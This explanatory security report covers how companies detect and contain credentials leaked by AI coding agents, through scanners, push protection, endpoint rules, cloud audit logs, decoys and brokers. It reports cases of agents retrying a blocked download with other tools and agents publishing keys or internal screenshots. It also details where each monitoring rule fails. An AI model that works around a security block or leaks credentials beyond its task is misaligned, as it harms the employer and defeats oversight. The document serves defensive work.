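Small changes in the surrounding text can make a scanner miss more credentials. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested scanners on fake credentials placed in different contexts, such as quotation marks, settings files and function calls. Mishra's own scanner detected at least 99.8% of them in ten contexts, but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. When the character after the credential wasn't on a built-in list, Gitleaks missed six of the nine credential types it could otherwise detect. TruffleHog had neither problem but recognised the fewest types.

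The hyphen problem is rarer in practice than the 52% suggests. Mishra calculates that it would affect one in 64 tokens of one common type and none of another. The three scanners had only ten credential types in common, too few for Mishra to rank the scanners.

Scanners can do much worse on real websites. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested several scanners on a set of 194 known credentials from web applications. Titus had a precision of 78.4% but a recall of only 20.6%, so it found about 40 of the 194. SecretFinder raised 1,402 false alarms. Websites often compress their code by shortening names and removing spaces, which makes it harder for a scanner to use context.

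### Blocking an upload with push protection

Scanning a public repository after an upload may be too late, because somebody may already have copied the key. Push protection scans the upload before GitHub accepts it. The commit already exists on the laptop at that point, but GitHub refuses to receive it. GitHub offers two versions:

| | Protection for users | Protection for repositories |
|---|---|---|
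| Default setting | On | Off |
| What it covers | Uploads from the user's account to public repositories | Uploads to repositories where an administrator has enabled it |
| Alert if someone overrides the block | None, unless the repository also has protection | Yes |

The version for users would apply to a sales manager whose agent creates a public repository under a personal account. If the manager or the agent overrode the block, the employer wouldn't receive an alert.

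When GitHub blocks an upload from the command line, it shows up to five of the secrets it detected and a link to options for allowing the upload. The better response is to remove the key from the commit that introduced it, not just from the latest version.

Push protection has several gaps, which GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope* lists:

- It blocks only the most recognisable kinds of credential, to keep false alarms low.
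- Some credentials come in pairs, such as Amazon's key ID and secret key. GitHub detects them only if both are in the same file.
- In public repositories, it doesn't scan uploads larger than 50 MB.
- A scan of a large upload can run out of time. GitHub then accepts the upload and scans it afterwards.

Uploads by agents could go over the limit more often than uploads by people, because an agent that commits a whole project folder may include data files and finished builds that a developer would have left out.

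### Data-loss rules on outgoing traffic

Push protection covers only GitHub. For other sites, a company can use data-loss prevention, which inspects outgoing traffic for sensitive content. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the company installs its own certificate on the laptop and routes the traffic through a program that decrypts it, checks it and encrypts it again. One rule might block any request that contains a key in a known format. Another might compare the text with fingerprints of the company's own credentials, which produces fewer false alarms but misses any credential the company hasn't registered.

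Such a rule could have caught the key in the opening example when the agent posted its notes to a public site, but it wouldn't catch a database export that goes directly from one cloud account to another.

The agent's connection to its model's provider is harder to handle. Once the agent has read a key, a rule that blocks keys would block every later request in the session, and employees would soon ask for an exception. If the company exempts the provider's web address, it may also exempt personal accounts, which often use the same address.

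When an agent uses a hosted model, its prompts and tool calls travel over the connection to the provider, so a company that decrypts this traffic could read them. But many companies may not decrypt it, or may lack software that can pick out a risky command. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026), which announces a product for monitoring prompts and tool calls, is too broad in arguing that traditional data-loss, network and endpoint controls mostly "can't see the prompt or the tool call".

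### Leaks that text scanners can't see

Scanners can miss a credential because of its form or its location:

| Where the credential is | Why a scanner may miss it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A screenshot or recording | Most scanners read only text | Software that extracts text from images |
| Encoded or compressed text | The string no longer has the expected format | Decoding or unpacking it first |
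| A file attached to a GitHub release | The file isn't in the repository's history | Downloading and scanning the attachments |
| A gist, a small snippet shared through GitHub | It belongs to a person's account, not to a company repository | Searching employees' accounts |
| Screen output | Nobody saves it where the scanner looks | Checking traffic or the agent's own records |

Data may be encoded for reasons other than hiding it. Programs often use Base64, which represents data with 64 common characters, to send files as text. An Amazon key that begins with AKIA begins with QUtJQ in Base64, so a rule for the original format doesn't match it, although anyone can reverse the encoding in a second. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* describes a published skill whose developer had put a Base64-encoded client secret in its code. Some scanners can decode such text, but only if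 they recognise the encoding.

GitHub's own scanning covers a repository's full history, the text of issues and pull requests, and "secret" gists, which are unlisted but open to anyone with the link. GitHub doesn't list release attachments among the things it scans. Glow recommends checking both releases and gists, including those in former employees' accounts.

A company that scans only repositories also misses leaks in its own chat and ticket systems. GitGuardian found that about 28% of incidents began entirely outside repositories, in services such as Slack and Jira. These incidents were more likely to be critical than leaks found only in code, perhaps because people share powerful credentials there when they need to fix something urgently. An agent could add to these leaks by including a credential in a status update it posts to a ticket.

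Scanners can miss credentials in an agent's screen output because, as Jha and colleagues observed, that output may never be stored where a scanner looks. This gap is the one most specific to agents. Jha and colleagues also found no realistic benchmark for such leaks, so a company can't compare products by how many they would catch. A vendor's figures for code in repositories are a poor guide to how well its product would catch leaks in screen output.

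A company can run its own small test for leaks by planting fake credentials. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send a planted key anywhere, so finding one outside the company almost certainly means a real leak. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) put uniquely marked fakes in test environments for OpenClaw and two related programs, then searched for them in nine output channels, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages, memory files and logs. All 406 of their tasks involved an attack, so their results don't show how often agents leak credentials in ordinary work.

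### Watching what happens on the laptop

Many companies already run endpoint security software on employees' laptops. It records which programs start, what started them, which files they open and where they connect. A security team can write rules that raise an alarm when these events match a pattern, even if the software can't read what the agent uploaded.

The security company Elastic published one such rule, *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*, in 2025 and last updated it in September 2026. The rule raises an alarm when a program with a name such as "claude", "cursor" or "codex" opens a file on a list that includes browsers' saved logins, the Mac's password store and cloud credentials.

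The rule would miss many of the leaks described so far:

- The list doesn't include .env files, so the assistant in the NordLayer case wouldn't have triggered it by opening one.
- The program that opens the file must have one of the listed names. An agent often reads a file by running a separate command such as `cat`, and then the program's name is "cat".
- On Linux, the rule can detect only the creation of a listed file, not an agent reading one.

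Elastic wrote the rule mainly to catch attackers who use agents to collect credentials, which may explain the first gap. Agents open .env files so often that adding them to the rule would probably cause many false alarms.

A second rule, Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* (2025), raises an alarm if an agent starts a program that compresses or encodes data and that program then tries to connect to an outside address within 30 seconds. As written, the same program must do both, so the rule would catch a Python script that packs a folder and uploads it, but not an agent that packs the folder with `tar` and then uploads it with `curl`. The rule also doesn't check whether the data included a credential.

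Rules that flag unusual destinations can also miss leaks to sites that a computer contacts routinely. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* flags agents on Macs that connect to sites they don't normally use. But the agents that published internal screenshots used GitHub, which a developer's laptop contacts all day.

### What agents' alarms look like in practice

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined alarms from Sophos customers' Windows computers over seven days in June 2026, counting cases in which Sophos software blocked an action by an AI agent or by a program the agent had started. Measured by number of machines, rules about access to credentials accounted for 56.2% of these cases, and rules about running suspicious programs accounted for 28.8%.

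The most common credential alarm came from a rule against decrypting a browser's saved credentials. In Sophos's example, Claude Code was using a popular set of skills to automate a browser, and one of the skills decrypted the browser's data to do this. Sophos calls this almost certainly harmless but thinks blocking it was right, because malware does the same thing.

In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website. Sophos blocked the first download tool because attackers often misuse it. The agent varied the command, then switched to a second tool, which Sophos also blocked. An agent that responds the same way to a blocked upload might look for a site that doesn't scan for keys. A security team should therefore check what the agent did after a block, even if the block worked.

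Sophos calls its data a first pass and doesn't say how many machines they cover or how many ran agents without triggering an alarm. The percentages could come from as few as 73 cases (with 41, 21 and 3 in the three largest groups), although the total could be larger. The data show which rules agents trigger, but not how often an agent triggers one.

Even a detailed investigation may not settle what an agent was doing. Elastic describes a case from July 2026 in which programs started by Claude Code on a Mac laptop sent a username and password to a temporary public web address, downloaded spending figures, and set up a connection that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet. They also set the connection to restart automatically. Elastic concluded that the records fitted either an intrusion or a developer testing a dashboard from outside the office.

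No single rule covered the whole sequence in that case. Elastic recommends linking the events into one session and continuing to raise alarms for serious outcomes, including those caused by a trusted agent. Even if a developer set up the connection, it was a risk because the laptop was reachable from the internet and the command showed a password.

### A sequence rule in plain steps

A rule for unintended leaks could combine the useful parts of these examples:

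1. When an agent starts, give the session a number. Apply the same number to every program the agent starts, and to every program those start in turn.
2. If any program in the session opens a file on the credential list, including .env files, note the file and the time. Don't raise an alarm yet.
3. For the next 30 minutes, watch for an upload by any program in the session, such as a Git push, a form submission or a copy to cloud storage.
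4. Compare the destination with a list of approved ones. For GitHub and cloud storage, check which account owns the repository or bucket, because the web address alone doesn't show this.
5. If the destination isn't approved, raise an alarm with the file's name, the commands and the destination.

Step 1 handles an agent that reads a file with `cat` and uploads it with `curl`, since both programs belong to the same session. Step 4 would catch an upload to an employee's personal repository, which a rule about unusual websites would miss. The company would have to put the model's provider on the approved list, or almost every session that read a credential file would raise an alarm. The rule therefore can't detect credentials exposed to the provider.

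A limit longer than 30 minutes would catch an agent that reads a key in the morning and publishes it in the afternoon, but it would also link more unrelated events. Even then, the rule would not detect a credential that the user pasted into the request or that a script printed from memory, because no program opened a listed file.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can be right about almost every session and still produce mostly false alarms, because leaks are rare. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions in a month and five of them leak a credential. The company could use one rule that reacts whenever an agent opens a credential file, or a combined rule that also requires an upload to an unapproved destination. All the numbers here are invented:

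| | Opening a credential file | Opening one and uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 80% |
| Harmless sessions that raise an alarm | 1% | 0.02% |
| Real leaks detected, on average | 4.5 | 4 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 2 |
| Precision | 4.5 / 104.5 = 4.3% | 4 / 6 = 67% |

The combined rule misses slightly more leaks, but it raises only six alarms a month, which a team can investigate properly. At 20 minutes per alarm, that takes two hours a month, compared with about 35 for the first rule. After weeks of investigating harmless sessions, analysts using the first rule might also start closing alarms without looking, which would largely cancel the benefit of its higher recall.

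The result depends heavily on the 0.02% rate, which would follow if 1% of harmless sessions opened a listed file, 2% uploaded something to an unapproved destination, and the two were unrelated (0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002). In practice they are often related. Publishing a website, for instance, requires both a key and an upload. If a fifth of the harmless sessions that opened a credential file also made such an upload, the rate would be 0.2%, which would produce about 20 false alarms and reduce precision to about 17%. A company should therefore measure the combined rate on its own sessions instead of multiplying the two separate rates.

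Real searches can have a precision as low as the first rule's. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) checked all 433 skills that an automated search of ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, had flagged for printing credentials. Only 22 of them, or 5.1%, printed a real secret. The search did not distinguish secrets from server names, file paths or partly hidden keys. It also missed real leaks. A manual check of a sample suggested there were about 125 more among 2,075 results that the search had left unclassified. In most of the leaks in that sample, the code read the secret in a different function or file from the one that printed it.

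AI models can sort candidates more accurately, but their test scores need the same adjustment. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained for this task scored 0.985 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Half of the 3,000 test strings were real secrets, a far higher share than in most code. If the model's precision and recall were both 98.5%, it wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless strings. If only one candidate in 100 were real, its precision would fall to about 40%.

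### What the agent's own records contain

Many agents keep a record of each session, typically containing the user's requests, the model's replies, the commands the agent ran, their output and the time of each step. Claude Code, for example, stores its sessions as text files in the user's home folder. These records can help investigators find credentials that repository scanners miss, because a password that a script printed on the screen usually remains in the session record.

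Session records can also help explain an alarm. Endpoint software may show that an agent opened a .env file and then pushed to a personal repository, but not why. The session record may show that the user asked for the upload, or that the agent chose the destination after another failed. In Elastic's July case, the user's request might have shown whether the agent was setting up a dashboard.

The agent's log also contains a copy of any credential the agent saw. According to Niu and colleagues, the log files of OpenClaw-style agents lack protections including hiding sensitive values and restricting access. Any program running under the employee's login can normally open these files, including a later agent, which might read an old session to see how an earlier agent solved a problem. The employee or an agent can also edit or delete the log, so a missing entry doesn't prove that something didn't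 happen.

Whether the employer can read the agent's session records depends on the account and the laptop. With a business account, the provider may give the employer's administrators access to stored sessions, depending on the product and the contract. With a personal account, the employer can normally read only what is on the laptop, and only if it manages the laptop. An employer that wants all the records in one place has to collect them from the laptops, usually with a security product.

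This collection can reveal a lot about employees, who ask agents about their own mistakes, a difficult manager or a medical appointment, often in the same session as their work. The record also shows how long each task took and how often the employee needed help, which a manager could use to judge performance. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* advertises a filter for employees' use of personal AI accounts, including the subscription level. The filter could help a company find work data in personal accounts, but it also shows the employer which AI subscription an employee pays for privately.

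A company can get most of the security benefit with less intrusion. Software on the laptop can scan the record locally and send the security team only the type of credential, the time and the destination, with the value hidden. An analyst would open the full session only after an alarm and with a second person's approval, and the company would log who looked. Reducing false alarms also protects privacy. With the invented numbers above, an analyst would read about 100 harmless sessions a month under the first rule and about two under the combined rule.

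## Detecting a leak at the place where the data arrives

Cloud services and code hosts keep their own records of what each account does, and an agent on a laptop normally can't edit those records. They are most useful when data bypasses the laptop, such as when a database export goes directly from one cloud account to another.

### What a cloud audit log records

In the earlier example, an analyst's agent exported the company's order database to a storage bucket in the analyst's personal account. Google Cloud's *AuditLog* describes the format of Google's records. The entry for that export would contain roughly the following:

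| Field | Content in this case | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's identity | The analyst's work email address | It is the same whether the analyst or the agent ran the command |
| Method | `cloudsql.instances.export` | It gives the action but not the reason for it |
| Resource | The company's database | None |
| Request | The destination and what to export | Google leaves out file contents and may omit other details |
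| IP address | Where the request came from | A VPN can hide the real location |
| User agent | The program that sent the request, such as Google's command-line tool | Google doesn't verify it |

Google has reserved another field, callerAgent, for requests from agents, but hasn't yet defined its contents. Agents that work through Google's own MCP servers are easier to recognise because those servers label their log entries separately, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*.

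The log may not contain the export. Google records exports in Data Access logs, which it turns on by default only for BigQuery, its service for analysing large tables. For Cloud SQL, which hosts ordinary databases, Google Cloud's *View instance logs* tells customers to enable these logs themselves. A company that enables them only after a leak can't recover the missing entries. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* says that one setting can cover a whole organisation, including projects that employees create later.

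Google doesn't log access to files that anyone can open without signing in, so if the export went to a public bucket, the company could find out when it arrived but not who downloaded it. If the bucket belongs to the analyst, any access records go to the analyst's project, where the company can't read them.

### Google's findings for exports by agents

Security Command Center, Google Cloud's security-monitoring service, searches these logs for suspicious exports and reports each one as a finding. Three of its findings cover data that an AI agent has sent to a public or outside location. Google Cloud's *Exfiltration* describes the one for public buckets, and the other two follow the same format:

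| Finding | What the agent did | What the analyst sees besides the account and the source |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud SQL to a public bucket | Exported a database to a company bucket that anyone can read | The destination file, how much the agent exported, and the label PUBLICLY_ACCESSIBLE |
| Cloud SQL to an external bucket | Exported a database to a bucket outside the organisation | The same details, with the label EXTERNAL_TO_ORGANIZATION |
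| BigQuery to an external table | Saved data in a table outside the organisation | The text of the query, a link to the job, and the source and destination tables |

For Cloud SQL, the analyst can see whether the agent exported the whole database server, certain databases, certain tables or the results of a query. This helps the company judge whether the export could have included customers' access tokens as well as their orders. The BigQuery finding is more precise because it includes the query, which usually shows which columns the agent copied.

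Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists all three findings as high severity by default. It lists a fourth, for BigQuery data that an agent saves to a public or outside bucket, as low severity. Google doesn't explain the difference. A team that looks only at high-severity findings would miss such an export.

Google recommends five steps:

1. Open the finding and note the account, the source and the destination.
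2. Check which permissions the account has.
3. Read the related log entries.
4. Look for related findings, and look up the technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
5. Choose a response. For Cloud SQL, Google suggests contacting the owner of the project that the data came from, suspending the account's permissions during the investigation, and restricting further exports.

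These steps suit an attack better than an accident. They don't include asking the employee what the agent was doing or removing the exported copy. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has a rule for Cloud SQL exports whose first step is to ask the account's user whether the export was legitimate. Elastic's *AWS RDS Snapshot Export*, a similar rule for Amazon's databases, recommends revoking the account's access immediately, although it warns that routine exports for testing can trigger the alarm. Asking first makes sense if only the employee can read the bucket, but a public bucket shouldn't stay open while the team waits for a reply.

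### How Google decides that an agent started the export

The findings cover fewer agents than their names suggest. Google built these detectors for agents that a company has deployed to Agent Runtime (previously Vertex AI Agent Engine), a service that runs them on Google's computers. Google Cloud made this clearer in an earlier version of the Cloud SQL finding, which described the export as coming from "an agent deployed to Vertex AI Agent Engine".

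Google doesn't publish the full detection rule, but it seems to depend on the account that made the request. In the sample findings, the caller's name begins with `principal://agents.global`, which marks an identity that Google issues to a deployed agent. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the agent's tokens work only in the environment where the agent runs, unless the company switches off this protection. So the name is good evidence that the request came from that environment rather than from someone using a stolen token. If the agent acts for a user, the logs include both identities.

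An agent on an employee's laptop has no such identity. If it exports a database with the analyst's login, only the analyst appears in the log. The export would probably trigger Google Cloud's general "Cloud SQL Data Exfiltration" finding, which covers the same two kinds of bucket. A security team that searches only for findings with "AI Agent" in the name would miss it.

The team could still tell that an agent was responsible by comparing the export time with the laptop's records. If endpoint software shows that Claude Code started Google's command-line tool in the same minute, the agent almost certainly ran the export.

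### Telling a company account from a personal one

Each company that uses a cloud service has its own tenant, a separate area with its own accounts and rules, but the provider often serves every tenant from the same web address. A filter that checks only whether traffic goes to github.com can't distinguish an upload to the company's repository from one to an employee's personal repository.

Tenant restrictions solve this with the provider's help. The proxy, which is the program that decrypts employees' traffic for data-loss checks, adds a line naming the company's tenant to each request. The provider then refuses any request from an account outside that tenant. Google and Microsoft have long offered this for their office services.

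On GitHub, the added line is `sec-GitHub-allowed-enterprise`, followed by the company's ID. GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available* (2025) says the restriction covers the website and the interface that programs use. Three weeks later, GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025) announced support for up to 20 company IDs and listed Git requests among those covered. Broadcom's *Restricting access to GitHub.com using EdgeSWG* gives a short rule that makes a commercial web filter add the line. GitHub should then refuse an agent's attempt to create a public repository with a personal login.

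However, the restriction works only for companies that use GitHub's managed accounts, which the company creates and controls. Many companies instead give their employees' existing accounts access to private repositories. An agent can then use the same account for company work and for a personal public repository, and the added line can't distinguish between the two uses. Many of the companies in Glow's screenshot study probably had this arrangement, since most of the public repositories were under employees' own usernames.

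The restriction also fails if traffic doesn't pass through the proxy, for example when an employee works from home without the company's VPN. Git can also upload over SSH, an encrypted connection. A web proxy can't add the line to SSH traffic, so the company would have to block SSH uploads separately.

GitHub's *EMU enterprise access restrictions via corporate proxies (public preview)* (2025) suggests that companies new to managed accounts use a version of GitHub that gives each company its own address under GHE.com. The filter can then recognise company traffic by the address alone. Developers would probably still need github.com for open-source code, so the filter would have to allow downloads from it and block uploads to it.

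Some web filters identify the account themselves by reading the username or workspace in the decrypted traffic. This can work for services without tenant restrictions, but the filter's maker has to support each service separately and update the filter when a service changes.

A company has no control over an employee's personal cloud storage bucket, so it has to set its rules on the sending side. Google recommends VPC Service Controls, which draw a boundary around chosen projects and can block exports across it. Google logs blocked exports by default, so the security team can learn about an attempt before any data has left.

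Google also lets companies deny particular actions to deployed agents, but its example policy contains a mistake. According to its comment, the policy bans creating or deleting storage buckets, but the code bans creating roles (sets of permissions) and deleting buckets. An agent with permission to create buckets could still do so under that policy.

### Searching employees' public accounts

If an upload gets past these controls, the company can look for its data where a stranger might find it. Glow advises starting with the people who commit to the company's private repositories. The search could work like this:

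1. Run `git shortlog -sne --all` in each private repository. This lists the name and email address of everyone whose commits are in its history, including former staff.
2. Match these people to their GitHub accounts.
3. Check each account's public repositories, including the files attached to releases, and its gists.
4. Search for internal web addresses, unreleased product names and the non-secret parts of credentials, such as Amazon's key IDs. Searching for a secret key itself would disclose it to the search service.
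5. Look through the images, or use software that extracts text from them.

GitHub can do part of this automatically. On 1 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a preview of public monitoring, which looks for secrets in public content across its site and tells a company which ones probably came from its staff. It links a secret to the company if the person's account belongs to the company or their email address uses the company's domain. The email check can find a personal account that the security team didn't know about. The service is open to GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers who pay for GitHub's secret-scanning product or its wider security package.

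GitHub calls its two attribution methods heuristics, which seems more accurate than its description of the attribution as definitive. An employee's personal account wouldn't match either test if it uses a private email address and has no connection to the company. A former employee's account may not match once the company has removed it. The announcement doesn't mention release attachments or images, so the service might have missed the screenshots that Glow found even if they contained a readable password.

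An unattributed key is hard to trace because a random string rarely identifies its owner. GitGuardian argues that finding public secrets is now manageable, and that it is harder to decide whether a key belongs to the company and how serious the leak is. A company that keeps fingerprints of its credentials can quickly tell whether a key is its own, at least for keys it knows about.

### What an employer may inspect

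The rules differ by country, but they usually depend most on whether the content is public or private. An employer can generally read a public repository like anyone else. But in the European Union, a list linking employees to their personal accounts is personal data even if the accounts are public. The employer needs a legal basis for keeping the list, normally has to tell the employees, and should collect only what the search requires.

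Employers have much less freedom to inspect private repositories, cloud storage and AI conversations in an employee's personal account. If a security analyst opens them through an account left logged in on a work laptop, the employer may break laws on unauthorised access. Many US states also restrict employers from demanding passwords to personal accounts. It is safer to ask the employee to check the account and delete the company's data, and to involve a lawyer if the employee refuses.

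Employees can reasonably object to a search that is too intrusive, even if it is lawful. Searching their public accounts for company credentials and internal addresses is easier to justify than reading all their hobby projects. For former staff, the employer could limit the search to material from around the time they worked there. It should tell employees in advance what it searches for, and it shouldn't use the results to judge what they do in their free time.

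### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key that gives access to nothing useful and raises an alert when someone tries it. For example, a company could create an Amazon key with no permissions and put it in a project's environment file next to the real ones. If an agent publishes the whole file and a stranger tries each key, the company learns the time and IP address of the attempt. If each laptop has a different decoy, the company also knows which copy of the file leaked. The decoy works even if the agent sent the file to a website the company can't search.

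But a decoy raises an alert only when someone tries to use it. In the NordLayer case, sending the environment file to the outside AI service would not by itself have raised an alert, even if the file had contained a decoy. A decoy also doesn't help if the agent publishes only the key it needed, as in the sales report example. An experienced thief may recognise common decoys and avoid them.

Decoys can also cause false alarms. An agent that can't sign in with one key may try the others in the file, including the decoy, though the request would then come from the employee's own computer. A scanner checking whether a key works can also trigger an alert. If the scanner belongs to another company, the alert is still a useful warning, because the scanner must have found the key outside the employee's company.

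### Alerts when someone uses a real key

A company can also watch for unusual use of its real credentials. Google Cloud's list of threats to AI services includes "New Geography for AI Service", apparently for use from an unfamiliar place. Datadog's rule for database exports assigns medium severity if the request came through a proxy that hides the user's location.

A request's location is weak evidence of whether an employee's own login has been stolen, because people travel and agents may run on cloud servers in other countries. A thief can also rent a server near the company. Location is much more useful for a key that only one of the company's servers should use, since a request from any other address is suspicious. Checking the address would also catch an employee's agent that found the server's key in a file and used it from a laptop. That might be harmless, but the company should probably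 know about it.

Alerts triggered by a credential's use come only after it has leaked, so their value depends on how quickly someone acts on them. In the attack that Sysdig reconstructed, the intruder gained administrator rights within ten minutes, leaving little time for a person to respond. The attacker who took METR's key used it for about three weeks, so an alert on the first day could have prevented most of the loss.

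### Where each kind of leak becomes visible

The table compares what a company could detect at each point if it had the relevant controls:

| Route out | What is visible | How early | What the company can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's context goes to the model's provider | Credentials in decrypted traffic or the agent's session record | During the session at best | Sessions on unmanaged laptops, and traffic that the company doesn't decrypt |
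| A push to the company's own public repository | A blocked upload or a secret-scanning alert | Before publication, or soon after | Passwords without a recognisable format, and text in images |
| A repository, release or gist in a personal account | An alert from public monitoring, or the page itself in a manual search | Soon after publication, or months later | Accounts with no known link to the company, and anything deleted before the search |
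| A web form or chat message | The text of the outgoing request, if the company decrypts it | Before the text leaves, if a rule blocks it | Encoded text, unregistered passwords and devices outside the company's control |
| A database export to the company's own public bucket | The account, the database, the destination and the amount exported | Soon after the export, if logging is on | Who downloaded the file |
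| A database export to an outside bucket | The same details, or a refused request if the company has set a boundary | Before the data leaves if the boundary works, otherwise soon after | Who reads or copies the file later |
| Any route, once someone tries the credential | An alert from a decoy or from unusual use of a real key | Only after someone has found the credential | Credentials that nobody has tried yet, and misuse that looks normal |

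## Containing a leak and keeping credentials away from agents

When an agent has published a working credential, deleting the page doesn't stop anyone who has already copied it. The company should respond in roughly this order:

1. Revoke the credential, or rotate (replace) it if a program still needs one.
2. Check the service's logs for anything somebody did with it.
3. Remove every copy.
4. Correct the instruction, skill or setting that led the agent to publish it.

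GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* also puts revocation first, and adds that it may be enough to solve the problem. According to GitHub's *Respond to a security incident*, anyone who has the full text of a GitHub personal access token can revoke it by sending it to GitHub, so a security team that finds one on an employee's personal page can revoke it immediately without the employee's help.

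The second step matters because an intruder may have used the credential to set up another way in. GitHub recommends looking for new deploy keys (which give access to a single repository), newly connected apps and unfamiliar automated jobs. These can keep working after the company cancels the leaked credential. The team should also save the logs and a copy of the published page before anyone cleans up.

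The last step is easy to forget, but without it an agent may well repeat the leak, because it starts its next session from the same files. A developer would probably be more careful after leaking a key. In the NordLayer case, if the company had replaced the credentials after the first session but left the project's instructions unchanged, the second session would have sent the new credentials to the AI service.

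A screenshot or customer record has nothing to revoke, so removing the copies comes first.

### Where copies survive a deletion

After a repository's history is rewritten, copies of a leaked credential can remain in other people's forks and on GitHub itself, in pull requests and cached pages. Anyone who has the old commit's identifier can open the cached pages. GitGuardian's *Demystifying GitHub Cached Views* explains that GitHub stores a repository and its forks together, so a commit that the owner deletes stays visible through the network of forks. Only the people who run the GitHub server can remove the cached pages.

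Colleagues also have copies on their own computers. If one of them downloads the cleaned history into an old copy and uploads the result, the key returns to the repository. An agent on a colleague's laptop could easily do this, because it takes only `git pull` and `git push`, which are routine commands. GitHub also warns that someone with an old copy can compare it with the new history and quickly find what the company removed.

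This effort may not be worthwhile for a key that no longer works. GitGuardian's *What to do if you expose a secret* points out that even a dead credential shows an intruder what systems the company uses, but hiding that seems a small benefit for most companies. Customer data is different because it stays sensitive.

An agent also leaves copies of the key outside Git. They may be in the session record on the laptop, in a saved "don't ask again" rule, in a skill, or in a conversation stored by the model's provider. The team is unlikely to find them all, which is another reason to revoke the key first.

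### When rotation breaks a running system

Unlike GitHub, GitGuardian advises teams to revoke a secret only after checking what it gives access to, whether anyone has used it and what revoking it will break, because an outage sometimes does more harm than the leak.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had such an outage during a routine key rotation unrelated to a leak. According to *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025), engineers created a new key for the company's file-storage service but left an option out of the command that installed it, so the key went to a development version of the service. Eighteen minutes later they deleted the old key, which the live service was still using.

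Nothing seemed wrong for about an hour, because the deletion took time to spread through the storage system. Then, for 67 minutes, every attempt to save a file failed, as did about 35% of attempts to read one. During the outage the engineers installed another new key and made the same mistake. Cloudflare now records the last characters of the key identifier that the live service is using, and staff must check that these match the new key before deleting the old one.

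Whether a company should revoke a leaked credential before or after replacing it depends on who can read the credential and what it allows. GitGuardian's *Remediation overview* reserves the slower approach of replacing first for lower-risk secrets, so its advice differs less from GitHub's than it first appears. If an administrator key is on a public page, the company should probably revoke it at once and accept the outage, since the intruder in Sysdig's case needed less than ten minutes. If a key has reached only the model's provider, the company usually has time to install the new key and check that it works before cancelling the old one.

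### Leaked credentials that still work years later

Many owners leave leaked credentials active for years. When GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026.

This measurement comes from GitGuardian, which sells help with finding and replacing secrets. Some of the working credentials probably belong to abandoned hobby projects and may not be dangerous. The leaks happened before coding agents were in common use, so the figure shows how slowly people replace leaked credentials in general.

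An expiry time limits the damage from a leaked credential when nobody responds. Suppose an agent publishes a page containing a credential at 10:00 on Monday, and the security team finds the page three days later. A one-hour token issued at 9:30 would have worked for only 30 minutes after the page was published, while a key that never expires would still work when the team found it.

| Time | Key that never expires | Token that lasts an hour |
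|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00: the agent publishes the page | Works | Works for another 30 minutes |
| Monday 10:30 | Works | Stops working |
| Monday 15:00: a stranger finds the page | The stranger can use it | The stranger can't use it |
| Thursday 10:00: the team revokes the credential | Stops working after 72 hours | Has been useless since Monday |
| If the team never finds the page | May work for years | Has been useless since Monday |

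How much the token's shorter life helps depends on how quickly people find the page. If finders arrive at random, on average once every m hours, the chance that at least one arrives within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/m). With one finder a day, the chance that somebody finds the credential while it still works is about 95% for the key (t = 72) and 2% for the token (t = 0.5). But if automated searches reach the page every ten minutes on average, the chance for the token rises to about 95%, so the team should check the logs for those 30 minutes even though the token has expired. If the page also contained a renewal token, the team has to revoke that too.

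### Letting a broker add the key

A company has less to rotate if the agent never receives the credential. In one common design, a separate program called a broker sits between the agent and the service:

1. An employee or administrator stores the key in the broker, where the agent can't read it.
2. The agent sends the broker a request that names the service but contains no key.
3. The broker checks whether the agent may make that request.
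4. The broker adds the key, sends the request to the service and returns the result.

The agent that repaired the sales report in the opening example could have tested its query this way. Its public notes would still have included the exact command, but the command would have contained only the connection's name.

Several recent designs follow this pattern. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, describes a broker that runs beside each agent and also limits the destination, frequency and size of the agent's requests. The agents' keys had previously been scattered across shell settings, environment files and configuration files that any user of the computer could read. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose giving the agent permission for narrowly defined actions instead of general access to a service. They have built a prototype and planned an evaluation.

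An agent can ignore the broker if it can still read the original key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) lists three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

- A program checks the agent's settings for built-in tools that would let it bypass the broker.
- The agent runs on a network whose only exit is the broker, with no access to the computer's own files.
- The secrets exist only in the broker, so a tool that bypasses it finds nothing to steal.

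The third is hard on an employee's laptop, which usually holds years of environment files and saved logins. Installing a broker doesn't remove them. Somebody has to find each key, move it to the broker and preferably replace it, because old session records may contain copies.

A broker also protects only the keys it holds. If the agent queries a database table that contains customers' access tokens, the broker returns those tokens in the result.

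### Corvic's test of its own vault

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* contains the most detailed test of a broker. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their company's product, Corvic Security Vault. An administrator creates a "connector" for each outside service, which holds the service's web address and key. The agent's code receives only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to the service's address, the vault adds the key where the code can't see it.

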